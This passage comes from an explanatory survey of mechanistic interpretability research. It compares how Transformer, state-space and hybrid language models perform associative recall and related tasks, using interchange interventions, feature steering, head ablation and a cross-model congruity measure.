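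All the models in the main comparison had two layers. The researchers varied the width (how many numbers each token's vector has) from 16 to 256, and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) from 0.00003 to 0.03. For each architecture and width, they analysed the model trained with the best learning rate. Each model went through 100,032 training examples 16 times and was scored only on its answer to the query. Each experiment used about 200 models, and the whole study took less than 10,000 GPU-hours.

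At width 256, the Transformer answered every test question correctly, Mamba answered 91.3% and Hyena 29.7%. Based reached 99.1% at its best width, while H3 and BaseConv learned very little at any width. On accuracy alone, Based and Mamba both look like good substitutes for attention.

### Where the answer comes back

The researchers then corrupted the key that the query asks about and used interchange interventions to put back original activations, one position at a time, just before the second layer. Recovery at the value points to induction, recovery at the query to direct retrieval by the first layer, and recovery at the key to direct retrieval by the second. These are the likelihoods of the correct answer at width 256, with normalised scores in brackets:

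| Architecture | Original | Corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% (0.01) | 100.0% (1.00) | 4.3% (−0.01) |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% (0.01) | 98.5% (1.00) | 7.1% (0.00) |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% (0.00) | 5.4% (0.01) | 90.3% (1.00) |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% (0.00) | 0.5% (−0.01) | 84.7% (1.00) |

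For Mamba, the normalised score is (5.4 − 4.9)/(90.3 − 4.9), or 0.006, at the value and (90.3 − 4.9)/(90.3 − 4.9), or 1, at the query. Attention and Based instead score high at the value and low at the query. No model in the table scores between what the two hypotheses predict, so the test separates Based from Mamba much more clearly than accuracy did.

H3 and BaseConv barely learned the task, so their normalised scores mean little. H3's likelihood falls from 1.0% on the original input to 0.6% on the corrupted one, and restoring the query brings it back to 1.0%. H3 therefore also scores 1.00 at the query, but the gap being recovered is only 0.4 percentage points. BaseConv's gap is 0.7 points, and its scores of 0.43, 0.71 and 0.57 at the three positions are noise. Hyena learned part of the task, and when it retrieves, it does so directly. Restoring the query recovers its likelihood in full,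 from 1.5% to 29.9%.

One Mamba model, with width 32, was an exception. Its likelihood was 74.4% on the original input and 3.2% on the corrupted one, and it recovered to 70.9% at the key and almost nowhere else. This model did all of the retrieval in its second layer. Models with the same architecture and training data can therefore retrieve in different layers, so "Mamba retrieves in the first layer" is a generalisation about a set of trained models that does not hold for all of them.

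Direct retrieval should need only one layer, so Arora and colleagues trained one-layer models to check. At width 256, one-layer Mamba reached 96.3%, better than the 91.3% of the two-layer version, and Hyena also improved slightly, to 31.6%. Attention failed with one layer, as did Based, whose single layer is just a convolution. This control is more useful than another intervention would have been because it tests the conclusion in a different way. The models that seemed to need an intermediate step are the ones that fail when they have only one layer.

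They also trained three-layer models and intervened on what each layer writes at the query. The successful Hyena and Mamba models usually retrieved in the first layer, though some Mamba models used the last one. The attention and Based models mostly retrieved in the second layer, as induction requires.

The researchers had accidentally given every architecture position embeddings, which tell a model each token's position. When they compared versions with and without them, the SSMs generally did better without, but attention at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.6% when they were removed. A Transformer that solves recall by copying each key to the token after it needs to know which token comes next. The drop is therefore further evidence for the induction account, but not proof, since a Transformer could also use positions for other purposes.

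To explain why the direct-retrieval models do worse, Arora and colleagues cite *Repeat After Me*, a 2024 paper by Samy Jelassi and others. It proves that a two-layer Transformer can copy strings of exponential length while a model with a fixed-size memory can't. This gives a reason to expect any of these SSMs to perform poorly on long enough inputs, but it doesn't explain why Based should beat Mamba on 32 pairs. The linear attention in Based also has a fixed-size memory, yet Based came within two percentage points of the Transformer here.

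### Inside Mamba's layer

"Direct retrieval" describes which layer performs the recall, but not how. Based and Mamba both contain short convolutions, and Arora and colleagues suspected that these were why the two models could compete with attention. They retrained Mamba with convolutions of size 3, 2 and 1, and with no convolution. The default size is 4, which mixes each token with the three before it.

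Accuracy jumped when the convolution size went from 1 to 2. A convolution of size 1 covers only the current token, while one of size 2 also covers the previous token, which is the key when the current token is a value. Mamba models with a convolution of size 1 or none at all failed to learn the task. Based also failed when a long convolution replaced its short one. But a short convolution isn't enough by itself, since Hyena has one and still got most answers wrong.

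This experiment shows that Mamba needed the convolution to learn the task under these training conditions. It can't show what the convolution does in the trained model, because removing a component before training changes what the model learns. To find that out, the researchers had to intervene between the convolution and the SSM within a single layer. Mamba's usual hardware-optimised code doesn't expose the activations there, so they loaded the trained weights into a slower implementation and confirmed that it performed the same. They then corrupted the key as before and restored the convolution's output at one position at a time.

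The key's information did move within the layer, but in nine of the ten models it unexpectedly moved to the next key. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the identity of C would arrive at F, one token later than induction in a Transformer would put it. In the remaining model, the convolution carried the information to the value, in the second layer.

The position makes sense given the size of the convolution. With size 4, the output at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so the SSM can write both C and 3 to memory together. The delay can't be essential, because models with a convolution of size 2, which covers only 3 and F at that point, could still learn the task. *Towards Universality* (2024) had already reported the same "off by one" preference in a pretrained Mamba model, whose convolutions merged neighbouring tokens and passed the result to the SSM one position late. The paper doesn't explain the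 delay. The agreement is still encouraging, since that model learned from ordinary text and the others from only keys and values.

A little algebra shows how one layer can both store a pair and look it up. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, reduced a Mamba layer to a convolution of size 2 and a memory that only adds. Let $x_t$ be the vector for token $t$. The part of the memory that matters for the answer is then

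$$h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t\,x_{t-1}^{\top},$$

and the output at a query $q$ is

$$y = h_t\,q = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\,\langle x_{\tau-1}, q\rangle.$$

When the layer reads the 3 in "C 3", it adds the product of 3 and C to its memory, which associates the 3 with C. When C comes up again as the query, the inner product is 1 for the token that followed the first C and 0 for the others, so the sum leaves only the 3. This works perfectly if the token vectors are at right angles to one another. A real model has far fewer dimensions than tokens, so its vectors are only nearly at right angles, and every stored pair adds some noise to the answer. Koren and colleagues show that recall succeeds with high probability only if the state size times the embedding width grows in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

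Koren and colleagues also examined the memory of trained models. Its raw numbers look meaningless, but when projected back onto the vocabulary, they closely matched the table of pairs in the input. Removing the convolution reduced accuracy to 0.06, about what a model would get by guessing among the values in the input. These two tests provide different kinds of evidence from Arora and colleagues' interventions, but all three support the conclusion that the convolution joins the key to the value, and the SSM stores and retrieves the pair. However, Koren and colleagues' circuit writes the pair at the value rather than at the next key, because a convolution of size 2 can only join the key and value there.

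### How much of the new verdict is a new definition

Arora and colleagues posted their paper in May 2025 and revised it in June 2025 and January 2026. In the 2025 text, they already thought that short convolutions were responsible for association in Mamba, but they classed Mamba as using direct retrieval, which they described as a one-layer mechanism that writes the association directly to the query. They listed their lack of access to the inside of the layer as a limitation. In the January abstract, they soften the old result, writing that the SSMs "seem to" compute associations only at the last state, and add that Mamba does implement induction, through its short convolutions instead of its SSM.

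This does not change the measurements between the layers. Restoring Mamba's activation at the value still brings the likelihood to only 5.4%, so Mamba still counts as using direct retrieval under the rule originally used to separate the architectures.

The intervention inside the layer added evidence about when Mamba associates keys with values. If the key's identity reaches the next key, and restoring it there brings back the answer, then Mamba has begun to make that association well before the query arrives. This rules out the literal reading of the earlier account, in which the association appears only at the end. Nobody could have learned this from accuracy or from the activations between layers.

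Calling the result induction requires a broader definition than the original hypothesis used. The original required a stored pair at the value that was visible between two layers. The new one requires only that the model join key and value first and look them up later. A model with a fixed-size memory has almost no other option, since it has to store the pairs before it sees the query. Almost any SSM that succeeds at recall would therefore count as doing induction, and we would learn little about Mamba in particular from the label.

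Based and Mamba divide the work in nearly the same way, since Koren and colleagues' simplified Mamba layer is linear attention with a convolution in front. In Based, the boundary between layers falls between the convolution and the linear attention, so interventions there detect the stored key. In Mamba, both steps happen before the boundary, so the same interventions miss it. The sharp contrast in the table therefore partly reflects how the designers grouped components into layers.

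This also makes the finding of "direct retrieval" in DeltaNet and Hyena less certain than it looks. Arora and colleagues ran the test inside the layer on Mamba but not on these two, so either model may have a hidden association step, similar to Mamba's or quite different.

### Keys and values that aren't neighbours

In associative recall, every value comes right after its key, which suits a short convolution. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall (ATR), to remove this advantage. Its inputs come from a probabilistic context-free grammar. This is a set of rules that repeatedly replace one symbol with several others, where each rule has a probability. Linguists use such grammars to describe how phrases nest inside sentences.

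Each rule in ATR has a head, the symbol at one end of what the rule produces. The head is the parent of the rule's other symbols, and the query asks for a symbol's parent. For example, if one rule produces "p X t" with t as its head, and another turns X into "q s" with s as its head, the resulting string is "p q s t". The parent of q is s, right beside it, but the parent of p is t, three places later. The model is not given the rules or the tree. The experiments used a grammar with up to five symbols per rule, 40 kinds of phrase and 20 symbols that could appear in the string.

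On ATR, as on the first task, Attention and Based used induction, storing the association at the value even when key and value were some distance apart. The other successful SSMs again retrieved directly. The attention result strengthens the case for calling the Transformer's mechanism induction, because a first layer that only copied the previous token couldn't join p to t.

More surprisingly, Mamba no longer needed its short convolutions on ATR. Without them, it learned the two-layer form of induction that Attention uses, with the key's information stored at the value between the layers. In the 2025 text, Arora and colleagues had concluded that Mamba relied on short convolutions for both tasks, but they had changed the convolution only on associative recall. The later experiment contradicted their conclusion about ATR.

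So Mamba can learn two-layer induction when its usual method isn't available, and its architecture alone doesn't determine how it solves a retrieval task. It is unclear why Mamba needs the convolution for recall but not for ATR. The tasks differ in adjacency, but ATR also used 20 symbols while recall used 8,192, which makes ATR a much smaller problem for a fixed-size memory. An experiment that changed one of these at a time could separate their effects.

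Models can also do fairly well on ATR by other means. One-layer Attention, which fails on ordinary recall, got 74.7% on ATR, compared with 96.3% for two layers. Some of that success may come from learning which parents are common in the grammar. When the researchers asked for a symbol's rightmost sibling instead of its parent, nearly every model scored above 80% at every width. They suspected that the grammar's rules often determined the answer, and that the answer was sometimes just the symbol in the query. A task that easy can't be used to distinguish architectures, even with interventions on their activations.

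### Induction didn't generalise better

Arora and colleagues reasoned that if a check for induction is a check for a robust solution, models that use induction should cope better with combinations they haven't seen. To test this, they put 80% of ATR's possible query–answer pairs in the training data and held out the other 20%. A model that had learned how to find parents should handle both sets, while one that had memorised which answers usually go with which queries should fail on the new pairs.

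Every architecture did much worse on the new pairs. Attention at width 256 dropped from 95.6% on familiar pairs to 68.1% on new ones. Mamba generalised somewhat, but less well than Attention, and more of its success on familiar pairs appeared to come from memorisation. Most surprisingly, H3 did poorly on familiar pairs but beat Mamba on new ones at three of the five widths, and it generalised almost as well as Attention. BaseConv hardly generalised at all, despite showing signs of induction on familiar pairs.

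For every architecture except BaseConv, the interventions gave similar results on familiar and new pairs, so the models that succeeded on new pairs were using the same method on both. BaseConv's induction scores were much weaker on the new pairs, and the researchers described its mechanism as more brittle than that of Attention or Based.

The researchers concluded that induction was no more general than direct retrieval, and the data support this. Attention used induction and generalised well. BaseConv also used it but did not generalise well, while H3 and Mamba generalised without it, at least in its two-layer form. Seven architectures are too few to rule out a modest advantage for induction, and they differ in much besides their mechanism. But predicting robustness from the position at which the answer comes back would have given the wrong result for both BaseConv and H3. The ordinary accuracy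 test on held-out pairs was more useful here, which supports the researchers' warning that mechanistic results still need behavioural ones beside them.

### Limits of learning or limits of training

Another explanation of the accuracy gaps is that SSMs can solve recall but are hard to train. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, argue this from more than 3,000 training runs, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours. They used multi-query associative recall, in which a model must retrieve the values of several keys from each input. Transformers learned the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena stayed near zero accuracy at most rates but jumped to almost perfect accuracy within a narrow range. A search over a few widely spaced rates could miss that range, and they showed that this had probably happened in an influential 2023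 study of recall by Simran Arora and colleagues (not Aryaman Arora, who led the intervention study).

Aryaman Arora and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each architecture over a thousandfold range, but some of their results still suggest trouble with training. A two-layer Mamba should be able to match a one-layer Mamba, since its second layer can add nothing, yet it scored five points lower. DeltaNet's likelihood of the correct answer was 85.3% at width 64, 55.5% at width 128 and 84.8% at width 256. Capacity doesn't shrink and then recover as a model gets wider, so at least one of those figures must reflect how the training went.

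Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that a one-layer Mamba can solve recall while a one-layer Transformer can't, even with a width of 2,048. When they added a convolution to the one-layer Transformer, its accuracy rose from 2% to 99%. Applying the convolution to the attention keys alone was enough, but applying it to the queries alone wasn't. The induction account predicts the result for the keys, because the position that holds a value gets a key containing the previous token, which the query can match without an earlier layer.

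They disagree about what happens when Mamba loses its convolution:

| One-layer model (Okpekpe and Orvieto) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without gating | 98% |

Arora and colleagues report that Mamba can't learn recall without the convolution, but in this table removing it lowers accuracy by one point. The conflict also matters for understanding the mechanism, because if Mamba can learn recall without the convolution, the convolution is a convenient way to join keys to values but not the only one.

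The amount of training may account for part of the difference. Arora and colleagues trained each model on 100,032 inputs with one query each, for 16 passes, which gave it about 1.6 million answers to learn from. Okpekpe and Orvieto used 100,000 inputs with between 4 and 64 pairs each, for 50 passes. If every pair is queried, that comes to between 20 million and 320 million answers, or 12 to 200 times as many. A model without a convolution may need more training to learn to join keys and values.

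Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, took up this dispute directly. They built one-layer models with equally large memories, switched single components on and off, and tested recall with 32 pairs. At first they trained all the models with the same learning rate, and then they tried three learning rates for each:

| Model | No convolution, same rate | With convolution, same rate | No convolution, best of three rates |
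|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 | 0.870 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 | 0.172 |

Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet whose memory can also fade, and Mamba-2 is Mamba's successor. With equal settings, the convolution added about 0.45 to both models' scores. Tuning the models without the convolution recovered most of that difference in Gated DeltaNet, as Okpekpe and Orvieto would expect, but nearly none in Mamba-2, as Arora and colleagues would expect.

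So there may be no single answer for all SSMs. The Mamba-2 result is also less conclusive than it looks. Boesch and Wee tried only three learning rates, each about three times the last, so they could have missed a narrow range that works, and they acknowledge that their implementation trains less well than the official one. They also deliberately kept the memory small. With wider models, every architecture they tried solved every version of the task, which suggests that the disagreement depends partly on how much memory the models in each study had.

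Evidence from other tasks suggests that the convolution plays a substantial role in Mamba-2. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that removing it reduced the model's performance to that of a simpler form of linear attention, both on synthetic tasks and in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu also considers associative recall too shallow for comparing architectures, because small models solve it easily, and prefers tasks that require several steps of reasoning. This is a fair objection to ranking architectures by their recall scores, but a weaker one to using recall to study mechanisms, because the task's simplicity lets researchers write down what each solution should look like. Arora and colleagues list the restriction to synthetic tasks as a limitation of their study, and results from large pretrained models have to be judged separately.

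Okpekpe and Orvieto compared accuracies and watched how the loss fell during training, and they saw no clear evidence of induction heads forming in the SSMs. But they didn't intervene on activations, so they can't tell how their convolution-free Mamba joins a key to its value. That model has only one layer, so it can't use the two-layer induction that Arora and colleagues found on ATR. Presumably the SSM's own update joins the pair, as the value token changes a memory that still holds the key. That process doesn't fit induction or direct retrieval as the original hypotheses define them. Corrupting the key in one of those models and restoring the SSM's memory one token at a time would show when the pair forms.

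## Comparing mechanisms in pretrained language models

Arora and colleagues could write down the plausible solutions to recall before training, and most of their models had only two layers to search. Researchers have neither advantage with a language model trained on ordinary text. Nobody has a full algorithm for passing a general-knowledge exam, so researchers can often only sketch the intended mechanism. The model may also reach one answer by several routes at once, so intervening on one reveals only part of the process. There are also far more places to intervene. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized Transformer, has 1,024 attention heads. Zamba2-1.2B, a much smaller hybrid of attention and SSM layers, has 2,560 heads. Token positions and combinations of heads add many more possible interventions.

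Unlike the recall experiments, comparisons between published models also do not control for training data. Companies train their models on different text, so a difference in mechanism may come from the text instead of the architecture.

### A language task with a known solution

Generating a dataset from a known algorithm can give researchers a definite intended mechanism. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used MQNLI, a set of artificial sentence pairs for natural language inference that combine words like "every", "no" and "not" in confusing ways. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm that produces the correct labels works out how each pair of matching words is related, then combines these relations phrase by phrase up to the whole sentences. This gave the researchers a tree of 14 intermediate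 variables to look for.

They trained a BERT model and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right, but on new examples BERT scored 88.5% and the BiLSTM 46.3%. Accuracy was therefore enough to distinguish the two models, but not to determine whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree.

The premise "some baker eats some stale bread" entails the hypothesis "some baker eats some bread", because "stale bread" entails "bread". If an intervention replaces the relation between these two phrases with its reverse, taken from another example, the answer should change to "neutral". For each variable and each candidate site, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest group of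 examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer in both directions, with at least one swap that should change the answer. This is stricter than an average success rate, because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group.

BERT had a sizeable group of this kind for almost every variable, while the BiLSTM's groups were much smaller. The best site for the relation between the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the premise's adjective. The researchers could read that relation with probes at nearly every site they tried, but swaps worked at only a few.

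BERT only partly matched the tree. The researchers tested each variable separately, and the group of examples could differ from one variable to the next, so the results don't show that BERT computes the whole tree for any one sentence. BERT was also trained on labels for the smaller phrases, so it had learned to predict the same relations that the researchers later found inside it. Without those labels, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The BiLSTM was trained on the same labels but developed much less of the structure, so the labels alone can't explain the result. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* later used interchange interventions during training to teach BERT these relations in full, on the hypothesis that it would then solve the task perfectly.

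### Swapping the middle step of a factual answer

Most factual questions have no such algorithm, but some imply an intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data.

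To find where to intervene, the researchers built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's MLP layers with 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They then traced how these features influenced one another on this prompt. The trace suggested that both explanations were partly right, because the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin and also used a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

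Since the replacement model is only an approximation, they tested the trace on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" barely affected the Texas features but weakened those that prepare the model to name a capital. For the main test, they found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The two-step hypothesis predicts this answer, whereas a model that relied only on a memorised completion should still have said "Austin".

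The swap shows that Haiku can retrieve the capital of whichever state it represents at that point, but not how much of its normal answer comes from this route rather than the shortcut. The strength of the intervention also matters. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, and they needed stronger injections when the replacement wasn't a US state. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried and that their published examples are the successes. The Dallas result is good evidence that a production model can reason in two steps internally, but it doesn't show how often such models do.

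Accuracy can measure how often a model answers such questions correctly, but not how it reaches the answers. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions that combine several facts, without letting them write out their reasoning. On two-step questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4 scored 17%. With the numbers from 1 to 300 added to the prompt as filler, the scores rose to 60% and 31%. The filler is unrelated to the question, so the models presumably used the extra positions for computation. Researchers would need an intervention to find out whether the intermediate fact appears at those positions and whether the answer depends on it.

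Later work has studied such intermediate concepts more generally. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the thoughts a person can describe and reason with, rather than to the brain's automatic processing. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended a tool from this research, the Jacobian lens, to models that take both images and text. The lens estimates how a small change in an activation affects the model's final state, averaged over many inputs, and gives each concept a direction that researchers can read or change. Changing these directions could redirect the models' answers to multi-step questions about images. The effect usually grew when Huang and Wang represented a concept by several words instead of one. This may be because one word captures a concept poorly, but using several words may also change more of the activation,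 which would probably move the answer more.

### In-context learning in Transformers, SSMs and hybrids

Given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a language model will continue with "Lima". It picks up the task from the examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Earlier research traced part of this ability in Transformers to attention heads whose output encodes the task, in this case "name the capital". The average output of such a head over many prompts for the same task is a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model do the task without examples.

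In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for function vectors in six models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two were Transformers (Llama and Qwen), two were SSMs (Mamba and Mamba-2), and two were hybrids (Zamba2 and Hymba). Zamba2 inserts an attention layer after every six Mamba-2 layers, while Hymba runs attention and Mamba in parallel within each layer.

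They first shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. After ranking the heads this way, they ran two tests on the top 2 to 20%. In the steering test, they added the heads' function vectors to prompts that contained no examples. In the ablation test, they replaced each head's output with its average over many tasks.

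On 17 tasks that rely on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, all the models learned from examples. Steering raised accuracy in the Transformers, Mamba and the hybrids but had little effect on Mamba-2, while ablating the top heads reduced Mamba-2's performance about as much as that of the other models. Someone who ran only the ablation test might have concluded that Mamba-2 used function vectors too. Together, the results suggest that Mamba-2 needs these heads for something, but that they don't represent the task in a form that can be added to another run.

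Most of the benefit in the hybrid models came from steering the attention heads, even in Zamba2, where 2,368 of the 2,560 heads belong to Mamba-2 layers. In Hymba, steering attention and Mamba heads together worked better than steering attention heads alone, so its Mamba heads also contributed.

The results were much less consistent on 16 tasks that require understanding a passage in the prompt, such as detecting hate speech. In most models, the top heads were largely different from those for stored knowledge, and steering them helped less. In Qwen, steering them lowered accuracy. Function vectors therefore explain in-context learning much better when a task relies on stored knowledge than when it requires understanding a passage.

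Grouping the models by accuracy on these tasks would have put Zamba2 with Mamba-2. Correct examples helped both only slightly and helped the other models more, but under steering Zamba2 behaved like a model that relies on attention. Both could still learn from examples. When Wang and colleagues consistently swapped the labels, so that "hate" might become "non-hate", every model learned the new mapping.

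Mamba and Mamba-2 are hard to compare head by head. Mamba isn't divided into heads, so Wang and colleagues treated each layer as one head, while Mamba-2 has many small heads per layer. Steering one "head" therefore changes a much larger part of Mamba than of Mamba-2. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2's heads may be too small to hold information about a whole task. If so, the information could be spread over several heads. They also steered whole layers at once, which is a fairer comparison, and found that Mamba's middle layers played a significant role. Differences in training text complicate the comparison further, since even Llama and Qwen differed somewhat despite their similar attention layers.

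### A few heads behind a benchmark score

SSMs match Transformers on many knowledge tests but usually do worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) suspected that MMLU's format was the reason. A model has to answer with a letter from A to D, so it must identify the correct answer and also find its letter in the prompt. The other knowledge tests in the study score the full text of each answer.

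The researchers removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. Its scores on the knowledge tests fell steadily, but its MMLU score held up until they removed one particular layer. They then took the smallest version that still did well on MMLU and disabled all but one attention head in each of its last two layers:

| Heads left in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
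| One in each layer | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Only the one in the last layer | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Only the one in the layer before | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Disabling either head reduces the MMLU score to chance (25%) but leaves scores on the knowledge tests unchanged. The earlier head, which Bick and colleagues call a gather head, collects the content of each answer option at the line break that ends it. The later one, an aggregate head, works at the end of the prompt, where it compares the line breaks and brings over the information from the best match. The damaged model has lost only the ability to match an answer to its letter, but someone who saw only the MMLU scores would think it had lost its knowledge.

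The drop from 66% to 25% is so large partly because the researchers had already removed most of what could have compensated. In the full model, they tested these two heads on a task much like associative recall, looking up a word in a list of 20 word–number pairs. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. They then used a similar look-up task to rank the heads in several full models and disabled the most important ones:

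| Full model | Type | MMLU, intact | 10 heads disabled | 20 heads disabled | Knowledge tests, intact | 20 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | Transformer | 60.3% | 53.1% | 32.2% | 60.5% | 58.7% |
| Llama-8B | Transformer | 68.1% | 61.9% | 38.1% | 68.5% | 64.8% |
| Llamba-3B | SSM | 52.5% | 42.6% | 41.3% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Llamba-8B | SSM | 60.7% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 69.1% | 68.6% |
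| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid | 65.1% | 63.0% | 57.3% | 70.6% | 67.5% |

The Transformers lose much of their MMLU score when 20 heads are disabled, while Llamba-8B's score barely changes. Bick and colleagues explain that SSMs spread the work over many weaker, overlapping heads. But Llamba-3B loses about ten points when the first ten heads are disabled and little after that, so the contrast is less clear than the two 8B models suggest. Ranking heads by disabling them one at a time also underrates any head that another can replace, so the SSM rankings may have missed some important heads.

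The evidence for hybrids is stronger because two different interventions point to the same split in roles between the attention layers and the rest of the model. In Zamba2-7B, disabling nine attention heads at the final position reduced MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. Wang and colleagues had steered a smaller Zamba2 on different tasks and also found that its few attention layers mattered most.

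Bick and colleagues also tested whether restoring attention would help an SSM. They trained a separate SSM layer to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then combined these layers into one model. The copy scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then put back one original layer at a time. Most replacements didn't improve the MMLU score, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%, recovering half of what the copy had lost. Restoring a single attention head in that layer raised the score to 44%, and restoring a second raised it to 50%. These gains are more persuasive than results from removal alone, because damaging a model can lower its score for many reasons but is unlikely to raise it.

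The researchers concluded that Transformers and SSMs develop the same gather-and-aggregate mechanism, which seems to contradict Arora and colleagues' finding of different mechanisms on recall. They attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' use of small models trained on synthetic tasks rather than large pretrained ones. The disagreement also comes partly from the level of description, since "gather, then aggregate" covers almost any process that collects information in one place and reads it later, just as the broader definition of induction covered Mamba's mechanism. And Arora and colleagues' Mamba models did learn a two-layer solution when the task changed.

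The evidence for a shared mechanism also comes from fewer independent models than it appears to. Llamba-8B was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's, so it may have copied the mechanism. Falcon-Mamba-7B is better evidence because it is an SSM that isn't a copy of Llama. After similar pruning, four of its channels were enough for it to score 52% on MMLU.

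### Testing for a shared mechanism without describing it

Deciding whether two models share a mechanism normally starts with a description of that mechanism, and the answer can depend on how broad the description is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid this step. Their principle is that two mechanisms are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They therefore compare families of models instead of single models:

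1. For each of the two models, find the circuit for the task, meaning the components that carry it out. Then change components outside the circuit to create variants that should still use the same mechanism.
2. Record the activations of variants from both families on the same inputs.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map can convert the activations of one into those of the other, in both directions.
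4. Check whether a variant is closer to a member of its own family than to a member of the other. Do this once from each side, and repeat for $n$ rounds.

If $s$ counts how often the member of the same family is closer, the score, which they call congruity, is

$$C = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

When two models share a mechanism, the member of the same family should be closer in about half of the $2n$ comparisons, so $s \approx n$ and $C \approx 1$. When the mechanisms are clearly different, the member of the same family is always closer, so $s = 2n$ and $C = 0$. If it is closer in 15 of the 20 comparisons from ten rounds, $C = 0.5$.

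The formula can give a perfect score to two unlike families. If one family's variants differ widely and the other's are nearly identical, the first family might lose all its comparisons and the second might win all of its own, which also gives $s = n$. Reporting each family's results separately would expose this.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and built each one into the weights of a Transformer. From each Transformer they generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 models had at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the algorithms. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm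 and low between models with different ones. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

Sun and Toneva then applied the method to indirect object identification, the task described earlier of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Previous studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task and that the Pythia models, a family released in many sizes, share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared their activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. Pythia-2.8B also matched Pythia-160M, which suggests that researchers could study the small model to learn how the large one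 does the task.

Pythia-160M was more congruent with GPT-2 medium than expected, and so was Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. These exceptions are unexplained, but Sun and Toneva suggest that similarities between the heads that copy names might be responsible.

A bigger difficulty is that GPT-2 and Pythia differ in many ways besides this circuit, including their training text. Their activations might be hard to map onto each other on any task, even one they solve in the same way. The calibration experiment can't rule this out because none of its models learned from text. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve with the same circuit, where congruity between them should be high. Creating the variants also requires knowing each model's circuit, so researchers still have to locate the mechanism, though they don't have to describe it.

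Scores from real models also need a baseline because two different tasks can score higher than two different algorithms. In GPT-2, Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 over all words between predicting the next word and identifying a word's part of speech, compared with 0.43 between different sorting algorithms. The variation between types of word was more informative than the overall score. Congruity was significantly higher for full stops and closing brackets, which depend largely on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

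### Which abilities a benchmark draws on

The same kind of intervention can test a benchmark instead of a model. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether benchmarks labelled "reasoning" or "commonsense" depend on the abilities they are named after. It defines ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, temporal reasoning and factual recall, and uses a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts matched a sample of the questions to the intended ability 92% of the time.

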